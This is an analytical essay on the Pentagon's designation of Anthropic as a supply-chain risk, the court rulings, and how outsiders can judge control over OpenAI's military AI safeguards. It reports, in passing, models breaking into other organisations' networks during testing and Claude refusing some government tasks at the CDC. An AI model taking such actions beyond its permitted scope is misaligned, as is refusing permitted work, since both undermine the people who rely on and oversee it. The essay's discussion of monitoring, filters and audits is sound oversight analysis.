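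Michael had argued the reverse in his memorandum, writing that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by restricting operations more than the law does, and that this met the statutory definition. On that theory, any licence that forbids a use, including those the Department had signed for years, would make the seller a supply-chain risk. Lin's reading fits this statute better, because "adversary" and "subvert" are hard to apply to a company arguing about a contract clause.

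The Department also skipped steps that Congress had required in place of the usual protections for contractors. Hegseth had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. He sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating against Anthropic. He said his office had taken over assessing AI suppliers after a reorganisation, but the Department had not amended the regulation.

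Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company making this First Amendment claim has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the timing, Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the passages about the press in Michael's memorandum.

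The government argued that it had objected to the contract terms and would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. This defence is in places stronger than Lin allows. Trump and Hegseth both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, but in the same posts both men also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, and Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto. They could easily have meant the company's refusal to sign.

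Other evidence supports her more clearly. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and praised Claude. The first mention of a supply-chain risk came after newspapers reported the dispute. A disagreement over contract terms also doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply. Michael's memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, which the company could have quickly corrected if given the chance. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order that contractors shun Anthropic.

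Her ruling left the Department free to choose any AI supplier and drop any other, as long as it uses lawful procedures. On her reading, though, it may not turn a decision to stop buying into a penalty that affects the company's business elsewhere. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and cleared several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

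In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) opposes Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He agrees that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but he argues that Lin undervalued the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to bar a supplier from work in which no commander depends on it.

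### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under FASCSA or the Constitution. Judge Neomi Rao joined him. In their view, weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

The main legal question was whether the danger must come from someone with a hostile motive. Anthropic argued that FASCSA requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The majority disagreed because the law covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. That wording doesn't mention motive, and Congress chose it when a statute about adversaries already existed. Anthropic's best reply is that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only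 things like those before it. Both readings are reasonable, but the majority's leaves the statute with very few limits, since every software company decides how its product behaves.

The majority then needed evidence that Anthropic could manipulate Claude. The government had dropped its claim about models already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited times Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

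The best-documented refusals are by the commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the repair, and she saw the episode as an ordinary customer-service problem. The episode matters more under the majority's test, which is whether a supplier's choices can stop a product from doing what the government wants, because a refusal shows that they can. But a past refusal is poor evidence that a supplier will interfere in future, particularly if the supplier fixed the problem when the customer complained.

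Anthropic also disputed Hegseth's finding that no measure less drastic than immediate designation was reasonably available. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and time to respond, but lets an agency postpone both when national security is urgent. The majority accepted the finding and also rejected Anthropic's speech and due process claims. The urgency is harder to see given that Michael was still sending contract drafts on March 4 and the Department planned to keep using Claude for six months. The government's best answer is that a war had begun on February 28 and it could not replace the model immediately.

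The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The statutes' different wording, "adversary" and "any person," can justify different results from the same facts. But Lin found retaliation in a record that overlaps heavily with the one before the D.C. Circuit, where the majority found no constitutional violation. Scope may explain part of the difference, since Lin judged three actions together, including a government-wide ban and a boycott that no law allowed, while the D.C. Circuit judged one designation. The judges also seem to have understood the cause differently. In its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. panel said a refusal by Anthropic prompted Hegseth's decision.

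Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary says she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not". A judge who thought Anthropic met the definition would have had much less reason to dissent, and at the hearing in May Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

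### The rehearing request and the removal of Claude

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's main complaint, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

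On November 18, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to defend because the case is the first major test of a statute that covers technology suppliers across the government. The government could more plausibly argue that the facts are unusual, since few suppliers will be in a dispute with a defence secretary just before a war.

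Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

The designation remains in force. The Department had set September 30, five days after the ruling, as the deadline for removing Claude from its systems. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to do. His answer, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), suggests that the removal from military operations is complete or nearly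 so, but it leaves room for other uses. The government had kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports cited in the California case, and in May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment."

Michael also gave a different reason for the designation than the one in his March memorandum. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, so companies that build weapons for the Department can't use Claude for their work. The talks failed over two other bans, and Claude had supported the Maven targeting system under the existing terms. Michael may have been describing the usage policy for ordinary commercial customers, which many defence contractors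 would have to accept. If so, the policy would be a real inconvenience for a missile manufacturer, but the manufacturer could buy another model.

The exclusion hurts Anthropic mainly through other companies. Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's orders blocked the broadest measures, and the company listed its shares in November at a value that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion. But the government had to win only once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, and contractors that rely on Claude for federal work still risk breaching their contracts or having to rebuild their products.

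### Whether the ruling reaches OpenAI's safety stack

The D.C. majority relied on a supplier's power to shape its model through training and updates. OpenAI also has that power. It trains its models' refusals, and it says it runs and updates classifiers after deployment, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If that account is accurate, OpenAI can affect the Department's work during an operation, while it is undisputed that Anthropic could not. OpenAI would therefore be the larger risk if judged by technical control alone.

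The government answers that OpenAI accepted all lawful use. On this view, the danger comes from a supplier that can limit the military and has said it intends to. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's people "don't want to do the things that we need them to do". A buyer who has agreed to a set of filters, knows roughly what they block and can ask for corrections also has little reason to call them manipulation rather than part of the product.

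This distinction is sensible, and a supplier's intentions matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on it, but it separates the two companies less clearly than the government needs. OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes but kept three red lines and what it calls full discretion over its filters. If a classifier blocks a lawful search because OpenAI thinks it amounts to mass surveillance, OpenAI is using software to restrict lawful use, as Anthropic wanted to do through a contract clause.

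The government has also undercut its own answer. In a filing quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it said it feared a secret change to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Department's terms. If accepting them would not have reassured the Department about Anthropic, OpenAI's acceptance can't explain why the Department considers OpenAI safe. The remaining candidate explanation is that the Department trusts OpenAI's leaders and not Anthropic's.

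An earlier agreement did not protect Anthropic either. The Department used Claude for two years under terms that included both bans, then decided those terms were intolerable. It could also change its mind about OpenAI's filters.

Suppose the Department's lawyers approve the search of protesters' location records from the earlier example, a classifier blocks it, and OpenAI refuses to lift the block. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Secretary could find that OpenAI is a "person", that it can manipulate the model through its filters, and that it has done so against the Department's wishes. He would also have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Using another company's model for that one search would be an obvious alternative, but the Department also had other models when it designated Anthropic, and the majority still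 accepted Hegseth's finding.

OpenAI would have better arguments than Anthropic did. If its discretion is written into the contract, it could say that the Department is getting the filtered product it bought. The published ban on deliberate tracking with commercial data would support the block in this example. OpenAI would also have more bargaining power, since the ruling permits a designation but doesn't require one, and the Department has already lost one leading supplier and would not want to lose another.

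Amodei answered the comparison differently in an internal memo that the press obtained. He dismissed OpenAI's safety stack as "safety theater", meaning that it wouldn't stop anything. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so it is not impartial evidence. But his criticism raises a problem for anyone defending both the designation and OpenAI's agreement. If the safety stack can block a lawful use that the Department wants, OpenAI holds the kind of power that the court counted against Anthropic, and if it can't, it adds little protection for the red lines beyond the contract's wording.

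CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in both courts. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of AI's risks among the people who understand them best.

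The threat of designation can affect a negotiation even if the Department never carries it out. A supplier has to consider that risk whenever an official asks for a looser filter, because it has much more to lose than the Department. If OpenAI terminates its agreement, the Department loses one of several models. If the Department designates OpenAI, the company could lose business from every defence contractor that uses its models for military work. Anthropic's direct award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the company feared losing billions. A company in that position may loosen the filter without a formal demand or any dispute visible to outsiders.

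Better contract terms could make this less likely. The parties could list the kinds of request that the filters block, set a time limit for reviewing a disputed block, and let either side suspend a single use while the rest of the work continues. If a dispute reached court, the company could show that the Department had known about the filters, had agreed to them, and had a milder remedy available. The Secretary would still have his powers under FASCSA, because a contract can't remove powers granted by Congress, but he would find it harder to justify using them first.

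## How outsiders judge the oversight

OpenAI's agreement may specify who can lift a block during an operation, but outsiders can't read enough of it to know. They have to work out who controls what from company statements, court records, procurement databases, released contract papers, and what officials tell the press and Congress.

Company statements give the most detail, but their emphasis depends on the audience. OpenAI was reassuring a public worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons when it wrote that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, so it had reason to play up its control. Anthropic had reason to play down its control when it told a court that it couldn't see prompts or alter a deployed model, because it was answering an accusation that it might sabotage the military. Both statements may be accurate, since the two companies' systems may differ.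 Anthropic's account has better support because an executive gave it under oath and the Department offered no evidence against it.

Court records cover only the issues in dispute. The Anthropic cases produced sworn evidence about Claude Gov but very little about OpenAI's classifiers or Google's filters. A supplier that never has a dispute with the Department may never have to describe its safeguards under oath.

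Procurement databases reveal even less about safeguards. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's prototype agreement shows that the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the potential value rose by one dollar, but it gives no terms. Outsiders can also miss a contract altogether. Poulson found that viewing OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command required a login to a government website, and that almost nobody had discussed the contract except a procurement analysis firm on LinkedIn.

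Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI into official databases to demonstrate a weakness, and they were still there when Poulson wrote. Lovelace said he could have entered any amount.

Press reports sometimes add detail to the short official announcements. The Department announced its eight agreements for classified networks on May 1, 2026. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) cited a source familiar with the deals who said the Department had agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights. If so, the second promise adds little, because the Constitution already binds the Department. The first could matter if the agreements fix the policies as they stood in May, but it is unclear from the source's description whether they do.

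### The records lawsuit

The best evidence about the contracts themselves comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept brought with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold some information, including classified information and confidential business information. The requester can challenge this in court, and a judge can read the withheld pages in private before deciding whether the agency must release them.

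The suit has produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and on later amendments. These documents include the arrangements for briefings and risk forecasts, as well as wording shared by all four agreements about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that the papers cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" on military use, since the companies announced firm red lines long after signing up to work on autonomous systems. Her evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a company can work on autonomous systems such as a robot that carries ammunition boxes or a drone that only takes photographs, and still refuse to let its model direct autonomous weapons. But the red lines do not mean that these companies stay away from military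 autonomy.

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out the descriptions of later work. The most important redaction for judging oversight is the text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. The heading could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of the Department, the Department's supervision of the system, or both. The hidden text might give OpenAI's researchers access to every log or require OpenAI to get permission before changing a filter.

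The government may have a good reason to hide some of this. A detailed section could identify a secret network or reveal what the classifiers look for, which would help someone evade them. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning whether OpenAI may suspend a use, or how many days the Department has to answer a complaint. The government could release those terms and keep the technical details secret.

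None of the Google or xAI papers released so far has a section on oversight. This doesn't yet show that OpenAI negotiated better terms, because those papers come from the earlier prototype work, while OpenAI's section appears in its agreement for classified networks. In September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent agreements. If those also lack an oversight section, that will be much stronger evidence that OpenAI negotiated better terms.

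The dispute over the phrase "minimal refusal rates" showed that even the government may be unsure whether a released page is the signed text. The same doubt could apply to pages nobody has disputed, because a company has less reason to point out that a page is only a draft when it makes the company's safeguards look strong than when it embarrasses the company.

### Six tests of control

Six questions help to establish how much control a safeguard gives a company and how much outsiders can rely on it.

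The company has to be able to see how the military uses its model, or it will learn of a breach only by luck. It also has to be able to act on what it sees, such as by blocking a request. If the government can override that action, the company has control only as long as the government tolerates it. The company can lose a power that the contract doesn't mention if the relationship worsens. Even a written power may fail if it depends on a policy that changes or a model that the Department replaces. Someone independent of both parties also has to be able to check the oversight, because the company wants to keep its customer and the Department wants to keep its model.

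The table applies these questions to OpenAI's agreement, which has the most public evidence. "Documented" means contract text, law or an official record supports the answer. Clauses OpenAI has quoted count as documented because the Department could easily expose a misquotation. "Claimed" means the answer relies on the company's own description. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

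| Test | Use limits | Safety stack | Deployment limits | Cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company see the use? | Unknown: the published clauses give no right to inspect | Claimed: it runs classifiers | Claimed: cloud-only deployment lets it verify use | Claimed: its researchers are "in the loop" |
| Can it act? | Claimed: it can terminate the contract | Claimed: it has "full discretion" | Unknown: it hasn't disclosed who runs the servers | Unknown: no published power to stop a use |
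| Can the government override it? | Documented: it can rewrite policies on which some clauses depend | Unknown: the oversight section is blacked out | Unknown: no published term on moving the model | Documented: it can withdraw clearances |
| Is the power written down? | Documented: OpenAI has quoted the clauses | Unknown: the quoted clauses don't mention filters | Claimed: OpenAI lists it as part of the agreement | Documented for engineers, claimed for safety researchers |
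| Does it survive a change of law or model? | Claimed: OpenAI believes the rules stay as they were at signing | Unknown: a new model would have different refusals | Unknown: no published term on later versions | Unknown: no published guarantee of continued access |
| Can anyone independent check it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only four of the 24 answers are documented, one of them partly. Two of the four describe the government's power over the company. None of the answers about the safety stack, which OpenAI relies on most, are documented. The safeguards may still be good, but an outsider who believes they are is taking OpenAI's word for it.

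The last row is unknown even though public bodies have some power to investigate. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records from within the Department, and the Government Accountability Office has surveyed some of its AI projects. Neither appears to have published a review of OpenAI's classified agreement. An auditor would also need access to the working system as well as the contract. To find out whether the classifiers catch surveillance of Americans, for example, the auditor would have to send test requests through the system and read a sample of the logs.

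The answers to the first two tests are firmer for Anthropic's Claude Gov, and after the California court's findings, both are no. The main evidence about Google's safety stack is still one unnamed person's report, and xAI has disclosed even less.

A drone project shows why the answers depend on more than one agreement. In January 2026, two Pentagon organisations launched a $100 million contest for technology that directs drone swarms according to commanders' orders. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.

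Suppose a commander tells the system to search the north side of a valley. The model converts the sentence into coordinates and a search command, and other software flies the drones. This wouldn't break OpenAI's ban on independently directing autonomous weapons, because a person gave the order and the model only translated it. If the model runs in a data centre, this arrangement also fits the company's promise of cloud-only deployment. OpenAI could perhaps see the command but not what the drones did afterwards. If Applied Intuition obtained the model under another contract, the February safeguards might not apply.

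### Independent testing

Critics were already asking for more openness when the Pentagon began its frontier AI projects, as DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported soon after the four 2025 awards. Heidy Khlaaf has since made the most specific demand, that independent assessors, rather than the companies selling the models, should judge the risks.

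One of her reasons is the companies' conflict of interest. She also told The Intercept that the companies focus their forecasts on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or a machine that threatens humanity. A company can sell more AI to a government that fears losing a race, and warning that AI could threaten humanity also makes the company's product look powerful. Officers need to know how often a model misidentifies a target, such as by mistaking a clinic for a barracks, and these warnings don't help them with that.

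Khlaaf also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' computer networks during testing. She doubts that companies that couldn't contain their models in their own tests are fit to help the Pentagon design guardrails. That is a fair reason to seek a second opinion, but not a good one for excluding the companies, because they know how they trained the models and have seen them fail.

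The usual alternative to trusting a company's word is for the customer to inspect the system. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubt that the Pentagon can do this well. Because many military AI systems are proprietary, it may lack the data it needs to test them properly and monitor their performance. It has also sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. Basic facts, including whether systems work and follow the laws of war, often remain hidden from Congress and the public.

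Their examples show how far a promising product can fall short. American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly simple jamming. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, didn't get an effective prototype and later reassigned the work to the defence firm Anduril. Although these products were not language models, a company's own tests of a language model could miss similar problems if they didn't resemble field conditions.

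Each new version of Claude Gov had to pass tests before it went into use, which is partial counter-evidence. But the Pentagon has little reason to look for misuse by its own commanders.

A tester would therefore have to be independent of both parties and still have access to classified information. Cleared staff at the Government Accountability Office or a national laboratory could run the same set of permitted and forbidden requests on each supplier's system, then publish error rates without revealing the requests. For instance, they could report that a system blocked 92 of 100 forbidden surveillance requests and 3 of 1,000 permitted ones. The public would learn far more from those figures than from the phrase "full discretion".

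### Contracts in place of law

Brianna Rosen, who directs an Oxford programme on technology policy, thinks better contracts would leave the main problem unsolved. Her central claim in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* is that companies wrote limits into usage policies because the government had no adequate rules of its own. Those gaps, on both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, existed before the Trump administration.

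Rosen also objects that OpenAI negotiated its terms quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman partly conceded the point about speed when he called the deal "definitely rushed". The two sentences added in March also support Rosen, because they address weaknesses in the surveillance clause that OpenAI had published only days before. Public criticism probably helped to improve that clause, but outsiders could not criticise the clauses that OpenAI and the Department kept secret.

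Rosen observes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. A British citizen's messages could fall outside both companies' red lines, even though Britain is a close ally. Britain's defence ministry also gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so a dispute between the US government and Anthropic could affect the ministry's systems. A better American contract wouldn't necessarily solve either problem, because allies don't take part in the negotiations.

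Jessica Tillipman's doubts about "regulation by contract", published by George Washington University, support the same conclusion. A contract binds the parties who sign it, so an American whose location data a model has analysed usually can't sue the Department for breaking a promise to OpenAI. If OpenAI decides not to complain, the promise may have no effect.

Procurement can be public, though. The General Services Administration published drafts of its AI clause for comment, and anyone can read the result. The Pentagon could publish a standard clause on AI oversight in the same way and keep only the details of particular missions classified. That would answer part of Rosen's objection and still leave commanders free to choose their tools.

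A statute could also bind every supplier, and the Department couldn't repeal it by memorandum. But Congress can write vague laws too, and a law enforced by officials in secret would still need the logs and inspectors that the contracts seem to lack. Rosen and Tillipman are right that contracts can't replace public rules, but those rules would need something like the contracts' technical safeguards to work.

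### The case for several layers

Defenders of OpenAI's agreement can reply that critics judge each safeguard alone, though the company designed them to work together. If a Department lawyer reads a clause too loosely, a classifier may still block the request, and if the classifier misses it, a cleared engineer may notice what the office is doing. Nate Evans, OpenAI's spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and that the signed agreement contains the same restrictions.

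A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the contract, a classifier and an engineer each miss 20% of forbidden uses. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% of those uses get past all three, the same as with a single safeguard that misses 0.8%.

The result changes if the failures have a common cause. For example, suppose an office wrongly labels a search of Americans' messages as foreign intelligence. The Department's lawyers and the classifier both approve the request because of that label. The engineer, who doesn't have permission to see the messages, assumes the lawyers have checked. If every failure happened like this, the three safeguards together would miss 20% of forbidden uses, the same share as one safeguard alone.

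OpenAI's safeguards depend on some of the same things. Its classifiers and cleared researchers both need access to a network that the government controls. The weapons clause and any classifier written to enforce it may rely on what the Department counts as human control. Cloud-only deployment makes monitoring possible, but it helps only if someone from the company is allowed to read the logs. Together, the safeguards are probably better than a contract alone, though less reliable than three independent checks.

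There is also a practical case for the agreement. The Department wanted models on classified networks in 2026, and Congress hadn't passed the laws critics want. If OpenAI had refused to sign without those laws, the Department could have used another company's model with fewer safeguards. This is a good argument for having layers in the meantime, but it doesn't justify hiding who controls them, since OpenAI could publish an outline of its powers without revealing a filter's design.

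### What Congress has asked for

Senator Elizabeth Warren's letters suggest that even elected officials, who should be able to see more than the public, can see little of the Department's AI contracts. On March 23, Warren (2026) questioned Hegseth about the designation of Anthropic. She wrote again on July 6, complaining that the Department had still given no details of the contracts except that they allowed lawful operational use on classified systems.

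The second letter asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, including changes proposed during the negotiations. Those changes would show what each company asked for and whether the Department refused it. Warren also asked whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, how the Department checks AI-generated targeting information, and what tests it uses to compare models for the same job. She asked for unclassified answers where practicable. Whether or not she received a reply, the secrecy continued into September, when The Intercept was still waiting for most of the classified-network agreements.

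Warren noticed that the Department cited only usage as evidence of success. It had announced that more than 1.3 million employees had produced tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents within five months. Those figures show that people use the tools and may find them useful, but not how many answers were wrong, how many requests the filters blocked or whether anyone misused a model.

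A letter from one senator is only a request, but a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold money. Congress can also ask the companies themselves, though that has become harder. In late 2026, President Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify and work with the White House on congressional requests for information about their work, according to a news item carried alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. As described there, the directive doesn't forbid companies to answer, but a company that has watched the Department exclude Anthropic may say less if it knows the White House is involved.

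The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would help only a little. It would write the human-judgment standard for weapons into law and press Hegseth to release the Minab investigation, which might reveal whether AI played a part in the strike. But neither provision would make a contract public. The committee has approved the bill, but both chambers still have to pass the same text before the president can sign it.

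### Reporting AI incidents

A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. A standard clause in the Pentagon's procurement rules already imposes a narrower duty on defence contractors, who must report certain cyber incidents, such as those affecting protected defence information, within 72 hours.

A disputed case from October 2026 illustrates this duty and its limits. WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of an unclassified network to an outside website. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) adds that WIRED's sources thought Accenture should have reported this within 72 hours. Accenture replied that it had met its obligations and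 that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. Nobody has publicly established whether the clause applied.

The frontier AI agreements may not contain the clause. They are other transaction agreements, so they would include the duty to report within 72 hours only if the parties wrote it in or another rule imposed it. The clause also concerns cyber incidents, so if a model wrongly listed a school as a military building without leaking data or breaching a network, the contractor would have nothing to report under it.

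The value of a new reporting law would depend on how it defined an incident. A useful definition would include serious targeting errors, filters that failed to stop a forbidden use, and safeguards that someone switched off. But a supplier may not know about any of these. Anthropic could hardly have reported a mistake by Claude Gov if it couldn't see the model's answers, so the Department would need to report what happened on its own networks, preferably to someone outside the office that used the model.

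### The working group and OpenAI's July principles

OpenAI also promised a working group in its March 2 update. It could help answer questions that a contract can't settle in advance, such as what counts as incidental surveillance when a model can read every message in a database. But the group can't provide an independent check if all its members come from the companies and the Department. Neither side appears to have published an account of the group's work.

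OpenAI's national-security principles of July 2026 go further by supporting legislation. The company has a commercial reason to want a law containing its red lines, because the law would also bind xAI and Google, and OpenAI would not lose business to them by keeping its promises. But general support commits a company to little. OpenAI's position would be more credible if it backed a particular bill that gave outside inspectors access to its logs, including those that might show its filters failing.
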